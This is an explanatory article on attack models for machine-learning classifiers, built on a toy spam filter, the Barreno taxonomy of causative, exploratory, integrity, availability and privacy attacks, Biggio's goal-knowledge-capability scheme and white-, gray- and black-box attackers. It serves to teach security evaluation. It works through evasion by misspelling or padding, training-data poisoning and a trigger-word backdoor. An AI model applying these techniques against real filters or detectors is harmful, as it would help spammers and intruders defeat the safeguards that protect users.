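# Attack models for pattern classifiers and the taxonomies of attacks and defences built on them

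## Why classifiers that face an attacker need an attack model

A pattern classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. Spam filters, virus scanners, network intrusion detectors and fingerprint readers are pattern classifiers, and most sort their inputs into "legitimate" and "malicious". Modern ones usually learn the difference from examples that people have labelled.

An attack model is a written statement of what an attacker wants from a classifier, what the attacker knows about it and what the attacker can change. Security writers also call it a threat model or an adversary model. Designers need one because some of the people who supply the classifier's inputs have a reason to defeat it. A spammer whose email a filter blocks will rewrite the email and try again. Standard accuracy tests don't account for this rewriting, so a filter can do very well in tests and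 still fail against a spammer who has studied it. The study of these attacks and of defences against them is called adversarial machine learning.

### How a classifier works and how designers test it

A spam filter does not work on the email itself. It works on features, which are numbers computed from the email, such as whether a given word occurs in it. Take a toy filter, which later sections use again, with one feature for each of eight words. A feature equals 1 if its word occurs in the email and 0 if it does not. The filter multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

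score = 2.0 prize + 1.5 free + 0.5 click + 0.3 offer + 0.2 cash − 1.1 meeting − 0.8 report − 0.5 thanks − 0.8

The filter delivers the email as legitimate if the score is below 0, the decision threshold, and otherwise blocks it as spam. An email with all five spam words and none of the other three scores 4.5 − 0.8 = 3.7. The filter is a linear classifier because it compares a weighted sum with a threshold.

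Features discard information. The toy filter, like many real ones, ignores word order. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give the example of a sales pitch, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", and a harmless-looking rearrangement, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that uses only single words as features cannot tell them apart.

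In practice a learning algorithm sets the weights. It starts from a training set, a collection of emails with their correct labels, and searches for the classifier *f* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

The sum runs over the training emails. Here *x* is an email's features, *y* is its true label, and the loss ℓ is larger for worse mistakes. The second term penalises complicated classifiers, which tend to memorise the training set and do badly on new emails, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

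Any such classifier makes two kinds of mistake. In security work "positive" means malicious, so a false positive is a legitimate input that the classifier blocks, and a false negative is a malicious input that it lets through. The toy filter makes both. A colleague's "Are you free at noon?" scores 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, and the filter blocks it. A spam email whose only listed words are "offer" and "cash" scores −0.3 and arrives. Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other, as these eight emails show:

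| Listed words in the email | True class | Score | Threshold 1 | Threshold 0 | Threshold −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize, free, click, offer, cash | spam | 3.7 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| prize, free | spam | 2.7 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| click, offer, cash | spam | 0.2 | delivered | blocked | blocked |
| offer, cash | spam | −0.3 | delivered | delivered | blocked |
| free | legitimate | 0.7 | delivered | blocked | blocked |
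| free, meeting | legitimate | −0.4 | delivered | delivered | blocked |
| report, thanks | legitimate | −2.1 | delivered | delivered | delivered |
| meeting, thanks | legitimate | −2.4 | delivered | delivered | delivered |

At a threshold of 1, the filter catches half the spam and blocks no legitimate email. At 0, it catches three quarters of the spam and blocks a quarter of the legitimate email. At −0.5, it catches all the spam but blocks half the legitimate email. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with one point for each threshold. The vertical axis shows the share of malicious inputs caught, and the horizontal axis shows the share of legitimate inputs blocked. The closer the curve is to the top left corner, the better the classifier.

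To estimate how well a classifier will perform in use, designers test it on labelled data that the learning algorithm has not seen. In cross-validation, the most common procedure, the designer splits the labelled data into, say, ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. The estimate is the average over the ten tests.

By such standards, spam filters were excellent twenty years ago. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, tested a standard Bayesian filter on 10,075 messages from his own mail. The filter, which works from how often each word has appeared in past spam and past legitimate email, caught 99.80% of the spam and blocked 0.06% of the legitimate messages. Yerazunis (2004), in *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy*, found that most Bayesian filters had stopped improving at about 99.9% accuracy.

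### The assumption behind cross-validation

All ten parts in a cross-validation come from the same past data, so the estimate holds for future data only under the stationarity assumption. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) defines this as the assumption that future data points follow the same distribution as the training set. The learning algorithm depends on it too, since a small loss on the training set is useful only if it predicts a small loss later.

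*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) splits the stationarity assumption into two parts. If *Y* is the class and *X* the features, then both *p(Y)*, the share of malicious inputs, and *p(X|Y)*, the distribution of features within each class, must stay the same between training and use. An attacker can change either. For example, a spammer can change *p(Y)* by sending more spam, or *p(X|Y)* by writing it differently.

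Suppose the spammer's email contains "free" and "cash". It scores 1.5 + 0.2 − 0.8 = 0.9, so the toy filter blocks it. If the spammer replaces "free" with "fr3e", for which the filter has no weight, the score falls to −0.6 and the email gets through. Even careful cross-validation on the old emails could hardly have revealed this problem, because nobody had a reason to write "fr3e" before a filter penalised "free".

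Data also change without an attacker, which is called concept drift, and some learning methods track this change. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) explain in *Adversarial Classification* that these methods do not solve the problem because they let the data change over time but do not let the change depend on the classifier, as a spammer's changes do. Drift and attacks also call for different tests. As Biggio and colleagues point out, a test for drift measures how quickly the classifier recovers after a change. A security test has to find the most relevant attacks before anyone deploys the classifier.

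An early experiment illustrates how much a filter's accuracy on ordinary mail can miss. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu took one short spam email, an advertisement for spyware removal, that two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, both recognised as spam. They padded it with random words from a list of common English words, making 1,000 versions at each length. With 50 added words, SpamBayes still marked 16 of the 1,000 as spam and was "unsure" about the rest. With 100 it passed 943 as legitimate, and with 200 it passed all of them. CRM114 caught every version at every length. Most Bayesian filters at the time had similar accuracy on ordinary mail, yet these two gave completely different results against an attack that took no skill.

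The test used only one email and two filters, and Wittel and Wu called for a larger one. Graham-Cumming also reports a criticism that the test emails carried little header information (sender, route and so on), which most Bayesian filters rely on heavily. The figure of 943 is therefore a poor guide to how SpamBayes would have performed in a real inbox, but it is still good evidence that accuracy on past mail and resistance to attack are different quantities.

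### Why the attacker has to be specified

In the early 2000s, people who worked on spam filters disagreed about whether spammers could beat a Bayesian filter by adding words to their messages. The programmer Paul Graham, who had popularised these filters, argued in 2002 that added words could not do much, because the words that count as innocent are the names of the recipient's friends and the terms of the recipient's work. These differ for each recipient, and a spammer has no way to find them out. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) noted that spam designed to get past the filters had begun to arrive, but that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. The companies Postini and Cloudmark claimed that the added words worked. Graham-Cumming observed that opinions tended to follow the product, since those two companies sold filters of another kind and the people who denied the danger had Bayesian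 ones.

His own attacks on POPFile, a Bayesian filter, largely settle the question. In the first, he added random words to a small spam email and sent it without getting any feedback. Only 0.04% of the modified emails got through. In the second, he put a web bug in each email, a remote image that loads when somebody opens the message, and used this feedback to train a second Bayesian filter on which words had helped. After sending 10,000 emails to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam email past the filter. Switching off remote images defeats this attack because the attacker no longer learns which emails were opened.

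Graham was right, then, only about spammers who get no feedback. The filter is the same whether or not they get it, so we can't say whether it is secure without specifying what the attacker can find out.

The attacker's resources matter just as much. Graham-Cumming later tried flooding a filter that retrained itself on every message it received. Each flooding email contained a single made-up word, to dilute the filter's statistics about real spam words. The share of spam caught fell from 99.80% to about 97%, but it took 341,700 extra emails to get 101 spam emails delivered, and he called the attack impractical. Knowing only that the filter can be beaten would therefore not help its designer.

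### Waiting for attacks or simulating them

Without an attack model, designers tend to find out about attacks when they happen. The attacker studies the classifier and evades it, the designer collects the new attack samples and retrains, and the attacker starts again. Researchers call this cycle the reactive arms race. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a spammer who writes "che4p" for "cheap". Once the designer retrains on the new spam, "che4p" becomes a spam word, and the spammer needs another spelling.

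Image spam is a larger case. In the mid-2000s, spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where text filters could not read it. Filter designers responded by extracting text from the images and matching them against signatures of known spam images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, which defeated both methods, and researchers turned to classifiers trained on visual features. The volume of image spam eventually fell. Biggio and colleagues say the countermeasures may have helped, but that images also required more time and bandwidth from spammers than text.

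In the proactive arms race, the designer attacks her own classifier before deploying it. She identifies the attacks that matter, simulates them, measures the damage, adds a defence where one is needed, and repeats the process with the new design. For the toy filter, she would misspell "free" herself before any spammer did. Biggio and colleagues call this a what-if analysis. They do not expect it to end the arms race, but they claim it slows each round because the attacker needs more time, skill and money to find a weakness. The argument comes from general security practice and seems reasonable, but it covers only the attacks that the designer thought of.

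Reacting to attacks also has merit. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek tested several word-adding attacks in 2005, and Graham-Cumming reports that in their tests regular retraining stopped all of them, even when the retraining data contained attack emails. *Pattern recognition systems under attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) therefore recommends combining reaction with anticipation of attacks.

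A simulation has to assume something about what the attacker knows, and the field bases this assumption on an old argument from computer security. The argument contrasts security by obscurity, which relies on keeping details of the system secret, with security by design, which means building a system that holds up even if the attacker learns them. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues treated the learning algorithm as common knowledge, which they described as standard practice in security. They allowed that a designer might keep the choice of features secret if only a few copies of the system are in use. They were more doubtful about keeping the training data secret, since an attacker who knows the subject already knows part of what the data contain. Someone who has never seen the toy filter would still guess that "prize" counts against an email and "meeting" in its favour. If the filter is a public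 product, the spammer can also install a copy and test each email before sending it. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues added a rule for doubtful cases, also borrowed from computer security, that it is better to overestimate the attacker than to underestimate him.

### From spam filters to deep networks

Researchers had fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers before 2004, but systematic work on attacks began that year, with spam. Graham-Cumming presented his POPFile attacks at a conference at MIT in January, and Wittel and Wu published their padding experiment. Dalvi and colleagues gave the first formal treatment, a game between classifier and adversary that accounts for each side's costs and gains. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley proposed a taxonomy that sorts attacks on learning systems by influence, security violation and specificity, and in 2010 they developed it in full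 and applied it to SpamBayes. Between 2013 and 2014 Biggio, Roli and others at the University of Cagliari turned the taxonomy into a procedure that starts from the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability and ends by measuring the damage.

Meanwhile, a separate line of research began with a paper circulated in 2013 and published in 2014, in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep neural networks for recognising objects misclassify images after changes too small for a person to notice. Such inputs became known as adversarial examples and drew far more attention than the spam work ever had. Many later papers dated the whole field from this discovery. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey that connects the two lines of research, calls this date the "primary misconception" about the subject and argues that the newer work had rediscovered phenomena already familiar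 from spam and malware. Biggio and Roli were defending the priority of their own group, among others, but the publication dates support their claim. By their account, the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers were spam emails padded with a few well-chosen words, about ten years before the image examples.

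## Sorting attacks by influence, violation and specificity

By 2006, researchers had published several attacks on spam filters, but nobody had set out how such attacks relate to each other. The taxonomy that Barreno and colleagues proposed that year, and extended in 2010, sorts them along three axes:

- Influence is about whether the attacker affects learning. A causative attack does so through control over training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits mistakes that the trained classifier makes.
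- Security violation is about the harm. An integrity attack gets malicious input past the classifier as false negatives. An availability attack denies service to legitimate users, usually through false positives.
- Specificity is about which inputs matter to the attacker. A targeted attack concerns one particular input, and an indiscriminate attack concerns any input of a broad class.

Each of the three axes has two options, which gives eight classes. The options are the ends of a scale, especially for specificity, since a spammer may care about one email, ten versions of it or any spam at all.

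The two violations correspond to two goals of a classifier in a security system, which are to keep attackers away from the system's assets and to keep them from disrupting normal work. A virus author threatens the assets, while a merchant who wants a competitor's web shop to treat its customers as intruders threatens normal work.

Barreno and colleagues illustrate all eight classes with attacks on a spam filter:

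| Class and name of the example | Targeted version | Indiscriminate version |
|---|---|---|
| Causative integrity: "the spam foretold" | Mistrain the filter to pass one particular spam email | Mistrain the filter to pass any one of several spam emails |
| Causative availability: "the rogue filter" | Mistrain the filter to block one particular legitimate email | Mistrain the filter to block legitimate email in general |
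| Exploratory integrity: "the shifty spammer" | Disguise one chosen spam email | Disguise any spam email that will get through |
| Exploratory availability: "the unwanted reply" | Flood one person's inbox with replies | Flood any of several people's inboxes |

"The spam foretold" targets a filter that retrains regularly on new mail. Before the campaign, the spammer sends harmless emails made from the words of the planned spam, like the rearranged watch advertisement. In the toy filter, a spam email with "prize" and "free" scores 2.7. If retraining on the harmless emails cuts the weights of these words to 0.4 and 0.3, the spam email scores −0.1 and gets through. The attack works only if the filter retrains before the campaign starts, and words that strongly indicate spam are harder to make look harmless.

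In "The rogue filter", the attacker reverses the trick by sending spam that also contains ordinary words, which the filter comes to associate with spam. A legitimate email with "free" and "meeting" scores −0.4 on the toy filter. If retraining raises the weight of "meeting" from −1.1 to −0.6, the email scores 0.1 and the filter blocks it.

"The shifty spammer" changes only the spam, for example by altering headers or replacing common spam words with rarer synonyms. He needs a way to find out which versions get through. Too much disguise also makes the advertisement less persuasive, which reduces his sales.

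In "the unwanted reply", the attacker sends a large spam campaign with the victim's address as the sender. The victim then receives bounce messages, vacation replies and angry demands to stop, and can no longer find her real mail among them.

Barreno argues in his doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008), that causative attacks are in one sense more fundamentally attacks on learning. Many kinds of system do badly on cleverly modified inputs, including those with hand-written rules, but an attacker can teach the wrong thing only to a system that learns from data.

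### The game between attacker and defender

Barreno and colleagues also describe each attack as a game with costs. A function *C(x, f(x), y)* gives the cost to the defender when the classifier *f* assigns the label *f(x)* to an input *x* whose true label is *y*. For simplicity, they assume that the attacker gains about as much as the defender loses, though they say their arguments don't depend on this. The assumption is only approximately true of spam, because a spammer who ruins his own advertisement to get it delivered loses something that the defender doesn't gain.

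The exploratory game runs as follows:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm *H*.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure *A_E* for producing the inputs that the classifier will meet in use.
3. The defender obtains a training set *X* from a distribution *P_T*, which the attacker does not control.
4. The learning algorithm produces the classifier, *f = H(X)*.
5. The attacker's procedure produces the distribution of later inputs, *P_E = A_E(X, f)*.
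6. The classifier labels a set *E* of inputs from *P_E*, and the total cost is Σ *C(x, f(x), y)* over all the inputs in *E*.

Only steps 1 and 2 are choices, and the rest follows from them. In step 5, *A_E* takes *X* and *f* as inputs, so the attacker can fit his emails to the finished classifier. In the worst case for the defender, he knows both completely. In other settings, he may know only part of the training data, or he may have to send test inputs and watch how the classifier labels them. Barreno and colleagues call this last method a probing attack, and Graham-Cumming's emails with web bugs are an example.

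The order of moves matters a great deal. In the exploratory game, the attacker can respond to the defender's new classifier, whereas in the earlier game of Dalvi and colleagues, the defender moves last, with a classifier that anticipates the attacker's best changes.

The causative game adds one power for the attacker:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm *H*.
2. The attacker chooses two procedures, *A_T* for the training data and *A_E* for the later inputs.
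3. *A_T* produces the training distribution *P_T*, and the defender obtains her training set *X* from it.
4. The learning algorithm produces *f = H(X)*.
5. The attacker's second procedure produces *P_E = A_E(X, f)*.
6. The classifier labels a set *E* of inputs from *P_E*, and the total cost is the same sum as before.

The attacker now influences *f* as well as *E*. How much he can influence *f* again depends on the setting. He may fully control a share of the training examples or only bias the data slightly, and he often can't choose the labels, for example when people label the training data carefully by hand.

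Influence thus determines which moves the attacker can make. Violation and specificity determine the cost function, with violation setting which kind of error has a high cost and specificity setting how many inputs count. The toy filter's eight emails and three thresholds show the effect of these settings. Suppose the defender's cost is 1 for each error the attacker wants and 0 for everything else. The targeted attacker in the last column wants only to have the filter block the legitimate email with "free" and "meeting".

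| Threshold | Cost if the attacker wants any spam delivered | Cost if the attacker wants any legitimate email blocked | Cost if the attacker wants that one email blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Even a choice as simple as the threshold depends on which attacker the defender expects. The best threshold against an integrity attack is the worst against an availability attack, while thresholds of 0 and 1 do equally well against the targeted attacker.

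Both games can also be repeated, in which case the players try to minimize their total cost over all rounds and each knows what happened in the earlier ones, much as in the arms race between spammers and filters. Barreno observes that a single round suits an attacker with a short-term goal, such as getting one virus through, while repeated rounds suit one who wants to keep getting through.

### Adding privacy violations

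The 2006 and 2010 versions of the taxonomy have no category for attackers who want information. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that someone might infer confidential facts about the training data from a classifier's decision boundary. In 2010 they gave the example of a spam filter whose treatment of certain words reveals what its users' email is about or who sends it. But they left such attacks to future research.

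In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) added privacy as a third kind of security violation, in which the attacker obtains information from the learner that compromises the secrecy or privacy of the system's users. This raises the number of classes from eight to twelve, because privacy attacks can also be causative or exploratory. Biggio and colleagues illustrate both with a detector for malicious PDF files. In the exploratory version, the attacker sends the detector specially made PDFs and draws conclusions from its answers. In the causative version, the attacker first adds malicious PDFs to the training data, with features that identify a particular author. He then tests whether the detector marks other PDFs with those features as malicious, from which he may learn something about who wrote the other files in the training set.

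Later work often discusses two privacy attacks: membership inference, which finds out whether a particular record was in the training data, and model extraction, which uses a classifier's answers to queries to build a copy of it. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risks of attacks on machine learning, lists both under privacy. Model extraction fits less well there because Huang and colleagues defined the category with users in mind, and the secret it exposes belongs mainly to the classifier's owner. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues had already distinguished attackers who want personal information for its own sake from those who want information that makes their next attack more effective. A copied classifier serves the second purpose because an attacker can test evasion attacks on it.

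Privacy also fits badly into the game. The sum in step 6 scores the labels that the classifier assigns, but an attacker can learn private information from labels that are all correct. Huang and colleagues treat privacy violations separately because they differ qualitatively from the other two kinds of violation. It is also unclear how to measure the harm of a leak. Barreno and colleagues point out that leaking a social security number does far more damage than leaking a nine-digit postal code, although both have the same number of digits. They asked whether a theory could be developed to measure the value of leaked information to an attacker.

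### Empty cells as a search method

The taxonomy can also help researchers find new attacks. Barreno and colleagues placed the published attacks in their table to find gaps. The exploratory integrity category already contained many, including attacks that added words to get past spam filters and several attacks on intrusion detectors. In one attack on an intrusion detector, the attackers rewrote known exploits to achieve the same result through a different sequence of system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. The detector examined only a few calls at a time, and each short sequence looked normal.

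The four causative classes had fewer entries, but one entry, a theorem, applies to all four. In 1993, Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved, for a standard theoretical model of learning, that an attacker who controls at least ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples can in general stop the learner from reaching an error rate of ε. For an error rate of 10%, that share is about 9%.

According to Barreno, he and his colleagues used the taxonomy to find kinds of attack that had received little attention, which led them to causative availability attacks on the spam filter SpamBayes. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues reported in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that they could make the filter useless with access to only 1% of its training messages. Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok had already published a causative availability attack, the "allergy attack" on Autograph, a system that generates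 rules for blocking computer worms. Their attacking machine first scans the network so that Autograph classifies it as infected by a worm. It then sends traffic that resembles legitimate requests to some service, and Autograph generates a rule that blocks those requests. Barreno's group also chose a causative attack on SpamBayes because they considered such attacks more interesting and potentially more harmful than the evasion that spammers already practised.

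The exploratory availability category is a better test of the method. In 2010, its only entry was a study of ordinary denial-of-service attacks on the internet, which don't involve learning. Barreno and colleagues suspected that an attacker who can't influence training has easier ways to deny service. They still suggested two attacks. An attacker could fake intrusions that appear to come from an innocent machine, so that an intrusion prevention system blocks that machine. Or he could delay everybody's mail by sending many emails with images to a filter that analyses images slowly. Four years later, Biggio and colleagues still wrote that exploratory availability attacks were possible in some applications but "not currently considered to be of interest".

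That judgement has not lasted. *FRAME* describes resource-latency attacks, in which the attacker crafts inputs that make a model take longer to compute its answer. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports a rising number of these attacks, also called sponge attacks. The same idea was behind the slow image filter of 2010, so the empty cell matched a real weakness, which researchers dismissed too quickly.

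But none of these slowdowns requires a classification error. The same is true of "the unwanted reply", where the filter correctly delivers the replies because they aren't spam. Barreno and colleagues define availability attacks as working "usually via false positives", which allows for such cases. The game can include them only if the defender also assigns a cost to inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

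A table of this kind reveals gaps only along its own axes. Before 2011 it had no column for privacy attacks, so researchers could not have found them by looking for empty cells. The number of attacks in a cell also depends on what researchers like to study. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018) sorted earlier attacks on classifiers by the three axes and again found that most of the attention had gone to exploratory integrity attacks. For spam, this focus matched what real attackers did, but the table does not guarantee such a match.

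### Attacks that do not fit neatly

Some attacks use both sides of the influence axis, tampering with the training data and with later inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker uses the training data to teach the classifier a secret trigger and later puts the trigger into malicious inputs. Suppose the toy filter adds new words to its list whenever it retrains. A spammer sends many harmless emails that contain the made-up word "zorvex", and the filter gives it a weight of −5. A spam email with all five spam words scores 3.7, but with "zorvex" added it scores −1.3 and gets through.

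The taxonomy counts this as a causative integrity attack, because any influence on training makes an attack causative. The causative game allows for it, since the attacker chooses *A_E* as well as *A_T*. Barreno and colleagues described a similar attack earlier, the "red herring" attack on the virus detector Polygraph. The attacker adds the same useless features to all the malicious training samples, so Polygraph learns that a virus must have them. He then sends the real virus without them, and it passes. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) calls an attacker causative if he can manipulate both training data and later inputs. But Biggio and colleagues also allow causative attacks that change only the training data, such as "the spam foretold", where the spammer sends his spam unchanged. A defender therefore can't tell from the label "causative integrity"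 whether checking inputs for triggers would help. She has to specify separately which data the attacker can change, and when.

A backdoor is also hard to classify by specificity. It looks indiscriminate because any spam can use the trigger, but it also looks targeted because the classifier treats emails without the trigger as before.

A different problem with the violation axis is that one violation can lead to another. If a filter blocks enough legitimate email, its user will probably switch it off and then see all the spam. Barreno and colleagues give this as one motive for an availability attack on a spam filter. Another is a business owner's wish to stop a competitor from receiving orders by email. Both attackers may send identical messages, and both attacks belong under availability, but the first attacker's final aim is an integrity violation. The taxonomy classifies the immediate effect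 on the classifier, so it is a poor guide to what the attacker ultimately wants. A single round of the game also leaves out this connection, unless the defender includes the user's likely reaction in the cost of a false positive.

Even the immediate effect of an attack is sometimes a mix of false positives and false negatives. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues defined an availability attack as one that causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable. By 2010 they had tied it mainly to false positives. Under the earlier definition, an attack that makes a filter block legitimate mail and also let in large amounts of spam is still an availability attack.

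All these definitions assume two classes, one malicious and one legitimate. Barreno and colleagues left other cases to future work, although SpamBayes has a third label, "unsure". When a program recognises objects in photographs, neither "cat" nor "dog" is the malicious class, so the term "false negative" makes little sense. Later authors have widened the terms. *FRAME* counts any attack that aims at incorrect predictions as an integrity attack. By that definition, "the rogue filter" violates integrity, while Barreno and colleagues use it as their example of an availability attack.

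The meaning of "exploratory" has changed even more. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues used it for attacks that discover information about the learner, for instance by probing it. In 2010 they emphasised exploiting misclassifications, and evasion became the standard example. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* uses "exploratory" only in the older sense, for passive attacks that extract information, such as membership inference and model stealing, and groups evasion with poisoning as "exploitative". "The shifty spammer" is therefore an exploratory attacker in the 2010 taxonomy but an exploitative one in the 2025 paper.

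## Stating the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

Two attackers in the same class of the taxonomy can pose very different threats. Both of Graham-Cumming's attacks on POPFile were exploratory integrity attacks, but only the one with feedback from web bugs worked. To simulate an attack, a designer needs a fuller description of the attacker, and in 2014 Biggio and colleagues proposed a scheme for writing one. It keeps the three axes of the taxonomy and adds what the attacker knows and what he can change. They assume a rational attacker, who chooses the attack that best serves his goal given his knowledge and capability, so the designer can work out the attack strategy from the rest of the description instead of guessing it.

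### The goal

In this scheme a goal is an objective function, a quantity that the attacker tries to maximize or minimize. The security violation and the specificity determine the quantity, as they do the costs in Barreno and colleagues' game. In an indiscriminate integrity attack, the attacker may try to maximize the share of malicious inputs that the classifier accepts. In a targeted privacy attack on a fingerprint reader, the attacker may try to minimize the number of test inputs needed to reconstruct one user's fingerprint from the reader's answers.

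The attacker's goal has to be more specific than "getting spam past the filter". Suppose a spammer has three emails that the toy filter blocks, one with "click", "offer" and "cash" (score 0.2), one with "free" and "cash" (0.9) and one with "prize" and "free" (2.7). He has time to change two words in total. If he wants as many emails as possible delivered, he misspells "click" in the first email and "free" in the second, which lowers their scores to −0.3 and −0.6. If he only cares about the third email, he has to use both changes on it, which lowers its score to −0.8. His knowledge and capability are the same in both cases, but he changes different emails because his goal is different.

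For classifiers with more than two classes, a description of the attacker's goal also needs what Biggio and Roli call error specificity. An error-specific attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as a car reading a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. An error-generic attacker accepts any wrong answer. Biggio and Roli point out that an earlier paper had used "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for this distinction. In the taxonomy, those words describe which inputs the attacker cares about, so readers have to check which meaning a paper uses.

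### Knowledge

The attacker's knowledge has five parts:

- the training data, such as the emails from which a spam filter learned;
- the features, which for the toy filter are its eight words;
- the learning algorithm and the kind of classifier it produces, for example a linear one;
- the parameters of the trained classifier, which are the toy filter's weights and threshold;
- feedback, such as whether a test email arrived.

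The parts of the attacker's knowledge overlap. A spammer who knows the toy filter's words, weights and threshold can calculate the score of any email, so he learns nothing more from the training data or feedback. A poisoning attacker also needs the training data, or a good estimate of them, because he has to predict what the filter will learn once his own emails are in the training set, and he can't do that from the current weights alone.

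Biggio and colleagues advise designers to rely on as little as possible staying fully secret. This applies the rule against security by obscurity to each part separately.

### Capability and strategy

Capability is the attacker's control over the data. The designer states whether the attack is causative or exploratory, whether and how far the attacker can change the class proportions, which samples of each class he controls, and which features he can change and by how much. The limits on feature changes must fit the application. Some features cannot change independently of each other, and a modified virus must still work as a virus.

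For the email with "prize" and "free", this last part determines whether the attack succeeds. An attacker who can misspell words gets the email through with two changes, but one who can only add words fails, even if he adds "meeting", "report" and "thanks", because the score is still 2.7 − 2.4 = 0.3. A designer who writes only "the attacker can modify the email" has not specified which of these attackers she is testing against.

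Biggio and colleagues filled in the scheme for three applications:

| | Spam filter | Login by fingerprint and face | Network intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get as much spam as possible delivered | Pass as one particular user | Get as many intrusions as possible accepted as normal traffic |
| Knowledge | Features, kind of classifier, weights and threshold | The user's identity and the traits that the system checks | Features, and that the detector learns a model of normal traffic only |
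| Feedback | Irrelevant | None | None |
| Influence | Exploratory | Exploratory | Causative |
| Class proportions | Unchanged | Unchanged | More malicious samples in the training data, up to a set share |
| Samples | Every spam email | The attacker's own login attempts | The packets that he adds |
| Features | Any words, up to a set number per email | The score for one trait, either fingerprint or face | All features of the added packets |

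The strategy then has three parts: how the class proportions change, what share of each class the attacker modifies, and how he modifies the features. Against the intrusion detector, he does not change the class proportions of later traffic, and he adds as many malicious packets to the training data as the limit allows. The detector's features are the frequencies of byte values in a packet, so the attacker shuffles the bytes in the packets of a planned intrusion. The frequencies stay the same, but the packets no longer do any harm that might lead somebody to discard them.

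The limits in the table are not equally well justified. For the intrusion detector, Biggio and colleagues stop at half the training data because they think it unrealistic that an attacker controls the majority. For the spam filter, they repeat the test with increasing numbers of words, so they do not have to justify any single number. For the login system, they assume that a fake fingerprint or photograph gets exactly the same score as the real trait. This lets them reuse genuine users' scores instead of making fakes, but they admit that the assumption may be too pessimistic.

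### White-box, gray-box and black-box attackers

Biggio and Roli later wrote the attacker's knowledge as a tuple, which is an ordered list:

θ = (*D*, *X*, *f*, *w*)

Here *D* is the training data, *X* the feature set, *f* the learning algorithm and *w* the trained parameters. A hat over a symbol means that the attacker does not know the item and works with an estimate. The common labels for attackers then correspond to particular tuples:

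| Label | Tuple | The attacker's position |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | (*D*, *X*, *f*, *w*) | He knows everything |
| Gray-box with surrogate data | (*D̂*, *X*, *f*, *ŵ*) | He knows the features and the algorithm, collects similar data and estimates the parameters from them |
| Gray-box with a surrogate learner | (*D̂*, *X*, *f̂*, *ŵ*) | He knows only the features for certain and also has to choose an algorithm |
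| Black-box | (*D̂*, *X̂*, *f̂*, *ŵ*) | He has to estimate everything |

The whole attack model fits into one line:

*D*\* ∈ arg max *A*(*D*′, θ), over all *D*′ in Φ(*D*₀)

*D*₀ is the set of samples the attacker starts with, such as his original spam emails, and Φ(*D*₀) contains every modified version of the set he can produce. *A* measures how well a modified set serves his goal, and the best attack *D*\* is the modified set with the highest value of *A*. *A* stands for the goal, θ for the knowledge and Φ for the capability. Because *A* depends on θ, the attacker maximises the success he expects given what he knows. If his estimates are bad, the attack can be far less successful than he expects.

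A white-box test gives a worst case only if the simulated attack is the best one available. If it is, a classifier that withstands an attacker who knows everything should also withstand one who knows less, even if more details leak later. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, poisoned an image classifier with full knowledge and freedom to change any pixel, and 70% of their attacks succeeded. When they discarded the changes in part of each image, the rate rose to 78%. They explain that smaller changes made the poisoned images less conspicuous as a group. An attacker with full control could have left those pixels unchanged, so 70% was not the worst case.

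Suciu and colleagues also object that white-box tests exaggerate the danger, since most classifiers in security products are proprietary. This is a good reason not to use the results to predict what attackers will do in the near future, but a weaker reason not to use them as a safety margin, which is how Biggio and Roli present them.

Black-box assumptions are easy to misread, although they look more realistic. Biggio and Roli dispute the claim that black-box attackers need no substantial knowledge. Anyone who attacks a malware detector knows what it is for and must know roughly what kind of features it uses, because adding code that never runs will not change the output of a detector that analyses programs as they run. The term "black-box" also covers different attackers. Suciu and colleagues compare two papers, one whose "black-box" attacker knows all the features and one whose attacker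 has only the raw objects.

The tuple does not include feedback, although feedback is often the black-box attacker's main resource. An attacker who can send ten queries and one who can send ten million have the same tuple. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks that copy a classifier by querying it, found that attackers without any real data usually need millions of queries. Services often restrict queries, which can rule such attacks out. A black-box attack model is therefore incomplete until the designer states how many queries the attacker can send and whether he sees only the label or also a confidence score.

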